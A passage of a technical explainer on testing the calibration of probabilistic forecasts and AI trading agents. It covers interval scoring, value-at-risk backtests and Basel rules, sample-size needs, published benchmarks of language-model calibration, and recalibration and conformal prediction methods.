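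Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal. They simulate outcomes many times as if the stated probabilities were correct, and mark the range where the resulting frequencies usually fall. If an agent's curve lies outside the band, chance is unlikely to explain it. The band is valid only if the forecasts are independent, and an agent's trades often aren't. A later paper with nearly the same title, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), recommends the miscalibration part of the Brier score over ECE, and quotes a review's warning that the choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results". Anyone who still reports ECE should fix the bins before the test starts.

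### Scoring ranges

The basic test of a prediction interval is its coverage. Ranges stated at 80% should contain about 80% of outcomes. Coverage alone doesn't show that the ranges are useful, because an agent could reach 80% by giving a range wide enough to contain any plausible outcome on eight days out of ten and a range of zero width on the other two.

The Winkler score prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for each miss. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. The factor is ten because an outcome should have a 10% chance of landing above the range and a 10% chance of landing below it. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the width every day, but reduces the penalty by ten times as much on days when the return lands above the range. These effects balance when the return lands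 above the range on one day in ten.

Suppose a share's returns over ten days are 0.1%, −0.3%, 0.4%, 0.6%, −0.7%, 0.8%, −0.2%, 0.9%, −1.2% and 1.5%, and three agents each state the same 80% range every day:

| Stated range | Days inside | Width | Average penalty | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5% to 0.5% | 4 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| −1% to 1% | 8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| −2% to 2% | 10 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

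Lower scores are better, so the middle agent does best. It missed by 0.2 points on one day and 0.5 on another, for a total of 0.7. Multiplying that total by ten and dividing by the ten days gives an average penalty of 0.7.

### Value at risk, the calibration test that banks must pass

Finance has long had a mandatory calibration test for forecasts of value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one day in 100, or 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year. Each such day is called an exception, and backtesting a VaR model means comparing how often exceptions occur with the stated probability.

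The Kupiec test asks whether there are too many exceptions or too few. With x exceptions in T days and a stated rate of a, its statistic is:

2 × [x · ln((x/T)/a) + (T − x) · ln((1 − x/T)/(1 − a))]

Kupiec's likelihood-ratio statistic is zero when the observed rate of exceptions equals the stated rate, and it grows as the two move apart. In large samples, the statistic for an accurate model exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the test uses that value as its cutoff. For forecasts at the 99% level over 250 days, a model with six exceptions passes with a statistic of 3.56, while one with seven fails with 5.50.

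A year is a short time for this test. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, reports that it catches a model with three times the stated rate of exceptions only 65% of the time in one year, and roughly 90% in two. (Campbell puts the cut-off at eight exceptions, but the 65% matches a cut-off of seven. With eight it would be about 50%.)

The Kupiec test ignores when the exceptions happen. Four in one week can do more damage than four spread over a year, and they suggest that the model didn't adjust when the market became more dangerous. The Christoffersen test compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. Suppose a model has four exceptions in 250 days, all in a row. Three of the four days after an exception were also exceptions (75%), compared with one of the 245 days after an ordinary day (0.4%). A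 model fails either test if its statistic is above 3.84. This one passes the Kupiec test with 0.77 but fails the Christoffersen test for clustering with 23.5.

The clustering test looks only at consecutive days, so it would miss exceptions that tend to come a week apart. A joint test checks both the number of exceptions and their clustering, but it is less likely to detect a problem when only one of them is wrong. In Campbell's example, a 5% VaR model has the right number of exceptions but too much clustering. Over a year, the joint test detects the problem 50% of the time and the clustering test 56%.

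### The Basel traffic lights

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital, the money a bank must have available to absorb losses. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank that calculates its market-risk capital with its own models to count exceptions to its one-day 99% VaR over the past 250 trading days. The bank counts them once using its actual profits and losses, and once using hypothetical ones calculated by revaluing the previous evening's positions at the new day's prices. The larger count determines the zone. A day without usable data counts as an exception.

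The chance of landing in each zone follows from the binomial distribution. For an accurate model, the probability of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probabilities for zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. The other columns, taken from the tables in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, give the same calculation for models whose exceptions occur at two, three and four times the stated rate.

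| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 42.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 54.5% |

A model that understates the frequency of large losses by half stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off would catch most bad models while rejecting few good ones. An amber result leads to a higher capital requirement and a discussion with the supervisor. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the capital multiplier and may ban the model.

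The multiplier scales up the capital figure from the bank's model. Five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13%, and ten raise it by a third. The reason for the 13% is that five exceptions in 250 days correspond to 98% coverage, and if returns followed a normal distribution, VaR would have to be about 13% larger to reach 99%. Older descriptions of the rules, including Campbell's, give multipliers of 3 to 4. Capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, but the backtest still counts exceptions to VaR.

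Trading desks are also tested individually, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, within 12 months has to use the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. The 99% limit is loose, since a desk with three times the stated rate of exceptions stays within it 96% of the time, according to the binomial table. The rules do not require the Kupiec or Christoffersen tests, though banks may run them. The traffic light tests only the number of exceptions, so clustering doesn't affect the zone, and the model with four exceptions in a row would be green.

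A model can also pass these tests and forecast worse than one that fails them. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared 1% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 futures on 3,617 days from 2008 to 2021. The simplest method, historical simulation, bases its forecast on the losses of the previous 250 days. It had exceptions on 1.3% of days and passed both the Kupiec and Christoffersen tests. A model that used intraday price moves had exceptions on 2.3% of days and failed both. But the intraday model had the better overall score, because its discrimination was more than three times as high. Historical simulation changed its forecast too slowly when a crisis began.

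The second model's failure still matters, since large losses occurred more than twice as often as it forecast. But a bank can correct that by widening the forecasts, while no such adjustment will give historical simulation the information it lacks. Dimitriadis and Puke provide separate significance tests for calibration and discrimination.

Someone deploying a trading agent can use the bank's test by having the agent state its VaR every evening. Testing more than one level makes better use of a short record, because a 95% VaR should have 12 or 13 exceptions a year, compared with two or three for a 99% VaR. In Campbell's simulations of models that understated VaR by 10%, a test that used several levels caught 36% of them in a year, compared with 19% for the Kupiec test at 99%. If the agent trades all day, the test also needs both of Basel's profit figures, because the positions the agent held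 the previous evening may account for little of its gain or loss.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose an agent buys contracts at 57 cents whenever it rates an event at 60%. If it is right, it earns 3 cents a contract before costs. If such events really happen 55% of the time, it loses 2 cents. Over n independent forecasts, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). For the gap of 5 points to equal two standard errors:

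2 × √(0.24 / n) = 0.05, so n = 4 × 0.24 / 0.05² = 384

Even 384 forecasts would catch the error only about half the time, because chance will often push the observed frequency above 55%. An 80% chance of catching it takes about 780. Smaller errors take more forecasts, in inverse proportion to the square of the error. For the same 50% chance of detection, an error of 10 points takes 96 forecasts and an error of 1 point takes 9,600. Only forecasts that the agent stated at or near 60% count toward these totals.

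The forecasts also have to be independent, and trades from the same day seldom are. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two large groups of agents that their own laboratory ran on crypto markets. In one group, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within a single hour. If its price then falls, the record will contain 1,544 bad trades that all come from one event. They found that error margins calculated trade by trade were about 2.5 times too narrow. The required sample grows with the square of that factor, so the 384 forecasts become 384 × 2.5² = 2,400 trades. At three trades per trading day, that takes more than three years.

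Even a small correlation can cause this. If a day has m trades and the results of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the trades were independent. The second group closed 6,400 positions in 47 days, or about 136 a day. At that rate, a correlation of 0.04 makes the margins 2.5 times too narrow.

The usual remedy is to treat the market day as the unit. The tester adds up the results for each day and calculates the error margin from how much the days differ. To do this, the tester commonly draws whole days at random from the record, with replacement, thousands of times, and measures how much the average varies. The 6,400 positions then count as 47 observations. For some agents, a day is still too short. If an agent forecasts the same interest-rate decision every day for a month, it has made about 20 forecasts of one outcome, so the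 decision is the unit. When turbulence lasts for weeks, the tester may have to draw blocks of several days.

Repeated checking can also produce a false result. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and testers often treat anything below 0.05 as a finding. Barton and colleagues saw one p-value move from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in, so whether they had a finding depended on when they stopped. They also tried 35 related definitions of one effect and found that only one was distinguishable from zero, about what chance would produce. They now fix the definition in advance or report every version they tried. Before comparing two versions of an agent, they also run two identical ones. In one such run the profits differed by about $3,500, so they treat any smaller difference as noise.

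### FinBench's 33 forecasts

Ghosh and Devarakonda's pilot of FinBench was well specified but had far too little data. Six language models made 33 forecasts for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on 15 January 2025. With three shares and three forecast times, the forecasts covered at most nine different outcomes, all of which ended at the same minute, and the sample included only one market day.

Four of the six models got the direction of all three shares right in the morning. Random guessing has a one in eight chance of doing that, and the models' results were not independent, since they all forecast the same three shares. The other two models gave Microsoft a 55% and a 56% chance of rising, and it fell. Ghosh and Devarakonda list these two forecasts among the failures revealed by the scoring, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong 45% of the time when it gives a 55% chance.

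The paper reports that the 80% ranges of several models had a coverage of 0.83 over three forecasts. This figure can't be the share of outcomes that fell inside the ranges, because with three forecasts that share can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The paper doesn't explain what else the figure might be.

The pilot was meant only to check that the software works, and Ghosh and Devarakonda don't use it to judge which model is better. A full run on the same three shares would produce nine forecasts per model each day. If the model stated 60% every time and its error margins were also 2.5 times too narrow, reaching 2,400 forecasts would take 267 trading days.

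## How well language models judge their own forecasts and actions

Published tests of language models' calibration seem to contradict each other. Nel (2025) reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that five leading models were badly overconfident about events on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that most of the models they tested on Kalshi events were better calibrated than the market's prices. The models in the two studies received different information and questions, and Nel probably misread many of the answers when scoring them.

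### KalshiBench and its scoring problem

Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 yes-or-no questions that Kalshi settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model saw the question and its settlement rules, but no news or prices. It answered yes or no, then gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes".

| Model | Correct answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Times it answered "no" | Times it put "yes" below 50% |
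|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 12.0 points | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 28.4 points | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 29.7 points | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 29.8 points | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 39.5 points | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |

Forecasting 40% every time, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.24, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better. But the last two columns are inconsistent. A model that answers "no" should give "yes" a probability below 50%, and GPT-5.2 did so in only one of 231 cases. It was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had just given. If so, when it answered "no" with 95% confidence, the benchmark treated that as a 95% chance of "yes" and gave it a very bad score if the event didn't happen, even though the forecast was good.

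Other figures in the paper support this explanation. When GPT-5.2 stated 90% or more, the event happened only 34% of the time, but its yes-or-no answer was right 72% of the time. Its average confidence was 80% and 65% of its answers were right, so it was overconfident by about 15 points rather than 39.5. GPT-5.2's score is much of Nel's evidence for concluding that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. Even allowing for the problem, all five models were overconfident, giving wrong answers 15% to 32% of the time when they were more than 90% confident.

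### What prices, news and the choice of questions change

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, tested 23 model set-ups on 1,367 events that Kalshi settled before 11 October 2025, giving them recent news and the current market prices. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the prices, which is a tie given error margins of 0.006. GPT-5's expected calibration error was 4.2 points, compared with 6.9 for the prices, and 18 of the 23 set-ups were better calibrated than the prices.

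Access to prices probably explains most of the difference from KalshiBench. On a sample of 100 events, Yang and colleagues compared forecasts made with prices, with news, with both and with neither. Forecasts made with prices alone were nearly as good as those made with both, and forecasts made with neither were the worst. The models also tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market. If prices are too extreme, a model can copy them, move them slightly toward the middle, and be better calibrated than the market without using any information that isn't already in the prices. This kind of calibration gives a trader no edge, and a simple betting rule lost money with all 23 set-ups.

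News can improve a model's probabilities while making its decisions worse. *Hindcast* (2026) replays past prediction markets with and without retrieved evidence. With the evidence, the small model Llama-3.1-8B got 91 markets wrong that it had got right without it, and corrected only 64 of its earlier mistakes. Its Brier score still improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because, according to *Hindcast*, it was less confident in its wrong answers.

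The choice of questions can change a score more than the choice of model. Sports made up 76% of Prophet Arena's events. When Yang and colleagues used a smaller sample in which sports made up only a quarter of events, GPT-5's Brier score fell from 0.179 to 0.128 and the market's fell from 0.188 to 0.149. On the original mix, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by only 0.011. Timing also matters. Several models were more accurate than market prices well before an event, but traders absorbed late news faster. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours, so their results don't cover an agent that trades up to the deadline.

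Models given only the question can forecast slightly better than the base rate. In September 2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the more recent half, the base rate scored 0.216 and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a score about 15% lower than the base rate's. Of the two Qwen models, the larger matched the base rate within the margin of error, and the smaller did worse.

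Li and colleagues treat questions settled from 30 June 2025 onward as new to the models, but three of the Claude models were trained on data from after that date, in one case up to January 2026, and may have seen some of the answers. Opus 4.1's training data ended in March 2025, so leaked answers can't explain its score. The study doesn't compare the forecasts with market prices, so it doesn't show whether any of them would have been worth trading on.

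Upgrading to a newer model may not help either. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, and the other Claude upgrade made no significant difference. Scores varied more by subject. Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, although the latter figure comes from only 34 questions.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Models are also overconfident in the ranges they give for numerical forecasts, even when they can search for news. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, and the answers came from later articles. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the answer.

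No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The best model therefore missed about twice as many answers as it should have, and the worst nearly four times as many. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points or less, so chance can't explain these shortfalls. Coverage on real forecasts may be even lower, because some questions partly tested memory. One of the paper's examples asks how much annual climate finance rich countries have agreed to provide by 2035, a figure they set at $300 billion in November 2024.

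When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for a range without saying how confident it should be, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%. The size of the answer mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Testing an agent's ranges for percentage returns is therefore a poor way to judge its ranges for trading volumes.

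Newer models usually had better coverage than older ones from the same company, unlike the Claude models in Li and colleagues' study, which asked for probabilities instead of ranges and didn't allow searching. A deployer can't assume that a new model is better calibrated for a particular job without testing it.

### Guessing at facts

A forecast can also fail because the model invented one of the facts behind it. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well models recall facts without search tools. Its score penalises a wrong guess more than declining to answer (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A model's "hallucination rate" on the test is the proportion of wrong guesses among all the questions it failed to answer correctly.

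Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In October, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 24 of the other 40 incorrectly and declines the rest, its rate is 60%, but only 24 of its 84 answers (29%) are wrong. A model with a lower rate doesn't necessarily know more. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, but Claude Fable 5.1 with the most correct answers, at 68%.

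These figures are only weak evidence of how well models forecast markets. Every question in the test has a known answer, and a model that doesn't know it should decline to answer. A forecaster asked whether a central bank will cut rates next month has to give a probability, because the outcome isn't known yet, and the test doesn't score probabilities. Many trading agents can also look up facts that the test requires a model to remember.

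The test matters more when an agent relies on its memory of similar events. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 Kalshi events from before the models' training cut-offs. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost all of their answers about weather and politics were wrong. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Yang and colleagues do not settle how much such false memories damage forecasts.

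### Four ways to get a confidence figure

The calibration results above all come from asking a model to state a probability or a range. Three other common ways to get a confidence figure measure different things.

| Method | What it requires | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | One extra line of output | The probability the model writes down | Often too high, and sensitive to the prompt |
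| Sampling repeated answers | Several complete answers per question | How consistently the model gives the same answer | A model can repeat the same mistake every time |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities of the model's words | How likely the model was to produce those words | Some providers don't supply them, and they can reflect wording rather than truth |
| A separately trained estimator | Past cases with known outcomes, and sometimes the model's internal states | How often similar cases turned out well | Errors grow when new cases differ from past ones |

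Yang and colleagues compared the first two methods on 100 events with five models. For sampling, they asked each model for a yes-or-no answer ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability. Sampling was less accurate than the other method for every model. It raised GPT-5's Brier score from 0.165 to 0.239 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.173 to 0.241.

The paper attributes the loss partly to the coarseness of ten answers, which can only give multiples of 10%. If a model said "yes" with exactly the probability p that it should have stated, using ten answers would add p(1 − p)/10 to the expected Brier score, which is at most 0.025. The increases were between 0.052 and 0.074, so coarseness can't be the whole explanation. More likely, a model that puts an event at 60% may answer "yes" all ten times, since "yes" is the better answer each time, and the method turns this into 100%.

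A cheaper method did better. Yang and colleagues asked each model for the probability of "yes" and, separately, the probability of "no", then averaged the first figure with 100% minus the second. If a model gives 60% to "yes" and 50% to "no", the result is 55%. This improved calibration for four of the five models.

Token probabilities need only one run of the model, but they can be badly wrong about markets, as they were in Singh and Rezaeimanesh's share-trading tests. They also depend on wording, because a model can be unsure whether to write "Paris" or "It's Paris" even when it is sure of the city.

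A separately trained estimator can correct or replace a model's stated confidence. Some estimators use the model's internal states, and others a record of its past runs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (August 2026), Lin, Lan and colleagues measured how many past runs two simple estimators needed. With 25 runs, the estimators were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence about three quarters of the time, and with 200 they almost always were. Extra runs didn't make them better at telling successes from failures.

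### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated run

An agent may take twenty steps to complete one trade, including searching for news, reading the contract, checking its balance and sending the order. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all twenty succeed in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of runs. An agent that states 99% confidence at every step is therefore calibrated on each step, but it still fails on almost one run in five.

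The 82% depends on the steps being independent, and they usually aren't. If one stale data feed causes every failure, all twenty steps fail on the same 1% of runs, and the whole run succeeds 99% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it succeeds only 80% of the time. The steps are perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so their calibration can't determine how often the run succeeds. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact figure is:

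P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. A planning program calculates the shortest way to finish from any point, and a step counts as wrong if it makes the remaining plan longer. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of completing all 20 without an error, but the agent did so 62% of the time. The product was too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

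Multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each step can still greatly overestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds, because small errors compound. If an agent states 95% confidence in each of four steps but each step succeeds 80% of the time, the product is 81%, while the run succeeds 41% of the time (assuming independence). In Lin and colleagues' tests on chains of four questions, calibration errors of 16 to 20 points per question became errors of 36 to 53 points for the chain.

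These calculations also assume that a single failed step ruins the run. But agents can retry a failed search or cancel a mistaken order, so it is better to ask the agent how likely the whole task is to succeed and test that estimate directly.

### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. At each step, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed. After the runs end, the tester calculates the expected calibration error across all these probabilities, using each run's final result as the outcome. The tester therefore doesn't need to know which steps were right.

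They compared the agents' figures with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. The baseline is estimated from how often the agent succeeded in other runs after reaching a given step. Besides calibration, they measured ranking, which is the chance that a moment from a successful run gets a higher figure than a moment from a failed one, with random guessing scoring 0.5.

| Task and model | Runs | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, step number | Ranking, stated | Ranking, step number |
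|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 300 | 12.5 points | 4.6 points | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Household chores, Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | 20.9 points | 2.1 points | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Household chores, Llama-3.1-8B | 416 | 65.0 points | 0.9 points | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On household chores, the step number was better on both measures. Successful runs tended to finish early while failing ones used up their 50 steps, so an agent still working at step 40 was probably going to fail. Llama's stated confidence on these chores tended to be higher in runs that failed. On the research questions, neither difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

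In one comparison, stated confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step number did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, answered the same 300 research questions in 2.7 steps on average, and with runs that short, the step number carried almost no information (its ranking score was 0.495). But Gemini's stated confidence was still far worse calibrated than the baseline, with an error of 24.8 points.

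The models' errors also changed during the runs, which a single average does not show. On the research questions, Qwen2.5-32B understated its chance of success by 17 points at the first step and overstated it by 32 points at the sixth. On household chores, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates went from 12 points too low in the first ten steps to 42 points too high in the last ten. Gemini and Llama were overconfident from the start and became more so.

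Recalibration can lower the average error without solving this problem. A single correction fitted to all steps cut Qwen2.5-32B's error on the research questions from 12.5 points to 2.8, but barely changed its overconfidence in late steps. A similar correction for Llama reduced the error to nearly zero by assigning almost every moment the same 11% chance of success, much like the forecaster that answered "30%" to everything.

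The errors also came early. In household runs with at least one wrong step, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama, and both models were about 85% confident in that action. The agent later undid the damage in roughly 60% of these runs, but no more than 10% of them succeeded, because it had used up too many steps.

None of these tasks involved trading, and the long ones were tested only on small models. But QuantSightBench found a similar pattern in forecasting. Coverage fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times, probably because models searched more on harder questions. The number of searches is easy to record, and a deployer can check whether an agent's stated confidence adds any information beyond that number.

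To run Lin and colleagues' test on a trading agent, a deployer first has to define success. Success could mean that the agent bought the right contract, in the right quantity, on current data and within its instructions. This is a better definition than profit because a well-executed trade can lose money by chance. The tester should report the gap between stated and actual success separately for early and late steps, and treat each run as one observation.

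## Keeping estimates accurate as markets change

If an agent's 80% forecasts come true only 65% of the time, its deployer can often adjust the stated probabilities without changing the model. The adjustment is based on past errors, so it works only while future errors resemble them. Errors can change when markets change or a vendor replaces the model, so the deployer has to keep testing both the forecasts and the adjustment.

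### Correcting stated probabilities

The most common correction, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve to past forecasts and their outcomes. It is easiest to follow in odds, which are p/(1 − p):

corrected odds = eᵇ × (stated odds)ᵃ

If a is 0.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). A slope a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50% instead, and b raises or lowers all of them. Temperature scaling, described earlier, is the case where b is 0.

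Isotonic regression groups forecasts into bins chosen from the data, as in Dimitriadis and colleagues' reliability diagrams, and replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin. This flexibility is dangerous when there is little data. In the earlier example with five forecasts, isotonic regression would turn a stated 70% into 100%, and a full Kelly bet at 100% stakes the whole bankroll. With thousands of outcomes, the choice of method hardly matters. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.0756 for isotonic regression and 0.0757 for Platt scaling on 4,974 forecasting questions.

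The deployer should fit either correction on past questions and test it on later ones. Testing on one held-out forecast at a time isn't enough if the agent forecasts the same event repeatedly, because its other forecasts of that event stay in the fitting data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that its own historical calibration results may be too optimistic for this reason.

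Platt scaling and isotonic regression can make forecasts worse when the record is short. In *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, Zając and Dyrek (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. Every Friday for 88 weeks from January 2025, Jev estimated the chance that the Nasdaq-100 share index would be lower four weeks later. Its average forecast was 48%, but the index fell only 38% of the time. Both methods made the forecasts worse. They started from only 26 known outcomes, and because the four-week periods overlap, even the full 88 weeks contain only 22 separate periods.

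A simpler correction cut the expected calibration error from 10 percentage points to 1.5. It shifts every forecast by the same amount in log odds, so that the average matches the index's long-run frequency of declines, about 37%. A forecast of 60% becomes about 48%. This correction needs a long history of the index but no outcomes from the test period.

Zając and Dyrek also simulated an investor who used half-Kelly stakes to divide money between a Nasdaq-100 fund and Treasury bills. The correction raised the annual return from 3.1% to 14.5% because the uncorrected forecasts had kept the investor mostly out of a rising market. The increase isn't evidence of forecasting skill, since no version of the forecasts predicted the index's direction better than the base rate, and holding only the fund returned 15.3%.

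### When the correction removes the signal

If the fitted slope a is zero, every forecast becomes the same number, and the agent's trades no longer depend on the model. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (Mohanty, 2026) describes an experiment that failed in a similar way. A language model read up to 25 headlines a day and scored their importance for US shares from 0 to 100. Mohanty tested whether the score improved forecasts of next-day risk for SPY and QQQ, funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100.

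Mohanty started with a forecast based on option prices, which already reflect how much traders expect the market to move. For each fund, Mohanty forecast the chance of an unusually large move and the variance of the return. A fitted weight determined how much the importance score changed each forecast. Mohanty required the weights to be zero or positive, assuming that more important news should not reduce risk.

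Fitting on 250 days from 2022 set all four weights to zero, so the 856 later scores Mohanty had already bought could not affect the results. When Mohanty allowed negative weights, all four became negative, but the forecasts didn't improve. The score's correlation with the size of SPY's next-day move was 0.14 and fell to about 0.06 after accounting for option prices, so those prices already reflected most of what the score could predict.

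A count of relevant headlines, which costs almost nothing, improved the variance forecast for SPY, and the gain remained significant after correction for testing four forecasts. But it worsened two of the other three forecasts, so it is a useful baseline but not a reliable signal. Mohanty added both the negative weights and the headline count after seeing the main result. The model also saw the dates of the events, so it may have remembered some of them.

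Mohanty proposes a check that would have stopped the experiment before it spent $16.17 on later scores. The tester first chooses the smallest change in the forecast that would matter, then fits the correction, varies the model's score across its usual range, and measures how much the final forecast moves. If it moves less than that minimum, the tester stops. A deployer can run the same check on an agent by changing the model's probability from 30% to 70% and seeing whether the order changes. Passing shows only that the model's output has an effect, which could still be harmful.

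### Building ranges from past errors

Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into ranges. Suppose a model forecasts a share's daily return and the deployer wants ranges with 80% coverage.

1. Hold out some days that the model didn't use in training. This example uses nine.
2. Calculate the size of the error on each day. In order, the errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points.
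3. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out days and α is the share of misses allowed. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 1.4 points.
4. Add and subtract that error from the new forecast. If the forecast is 0.5%, the range is −0.9% to 1.9%.

The method requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new observations is equally likely. If the ten errors are ranked by size, the new one is therefore equally likely to take any of the ten places. In eight of those places it is no larger than 1.4 points, so the range has at least an 80% probability of containing the return. This holds even if the model is poor or the errors don't follow a normal distribution.

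A change in market regime breaks this assumption, because errors from a turbulent week are larger than errors from the calm months before it. If the errors are normally distributed and their typical size doubles overnight, ranges that used to cover 80% of outcomes cover only about 48%. One remedy, which *ARTEMIS* (2026) uses for financial forecasts, is to keep only the most recent errors. But even a month into a crisis, only about 21 of the last 250 errors come from the crisis, and the rest are from calmer days.

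Even with exchangeable data, the 80% is an average over all forecasts. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) applied 90% conformal ranges to forecasts of how US shares would rank against each other. The ranges covered 98.2% of outcomes for the least uncertain forecasts and 78.0% for the most uncertain. A follow-up found that forecasts tended to be most uncertain for shares with extreme predicted ranks, which are the ones a ranking-based strategy buys or sells. The deployer therefore has to measure coverage on the trades the agent makes.

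A range with the right coverage can also protect poorly against losses. The misses on a 90% range could all be large losses, and returns would then fall below its lower end 10% of the time instead of 5%. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) raises this objection to using the lower end as a value at risk. A loss forecast needs its own one-sided calculation, in which only errors that underestimated the loss widen the limit.

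### Widening the range after a miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, changes the range after each outcome. Each day the agent builds a conformal range using the current value α(t), observes whether the outcome falls inside, and updates:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, err(t) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. A smaller α(t) gives a wider range. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, a miss on the first day moves α(t) from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055. A hit would instead move it to 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.105. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α(t) stays level on average only if one forecast in ten misses.

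Gibbs and Candès prove that after T forecasts, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most:

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

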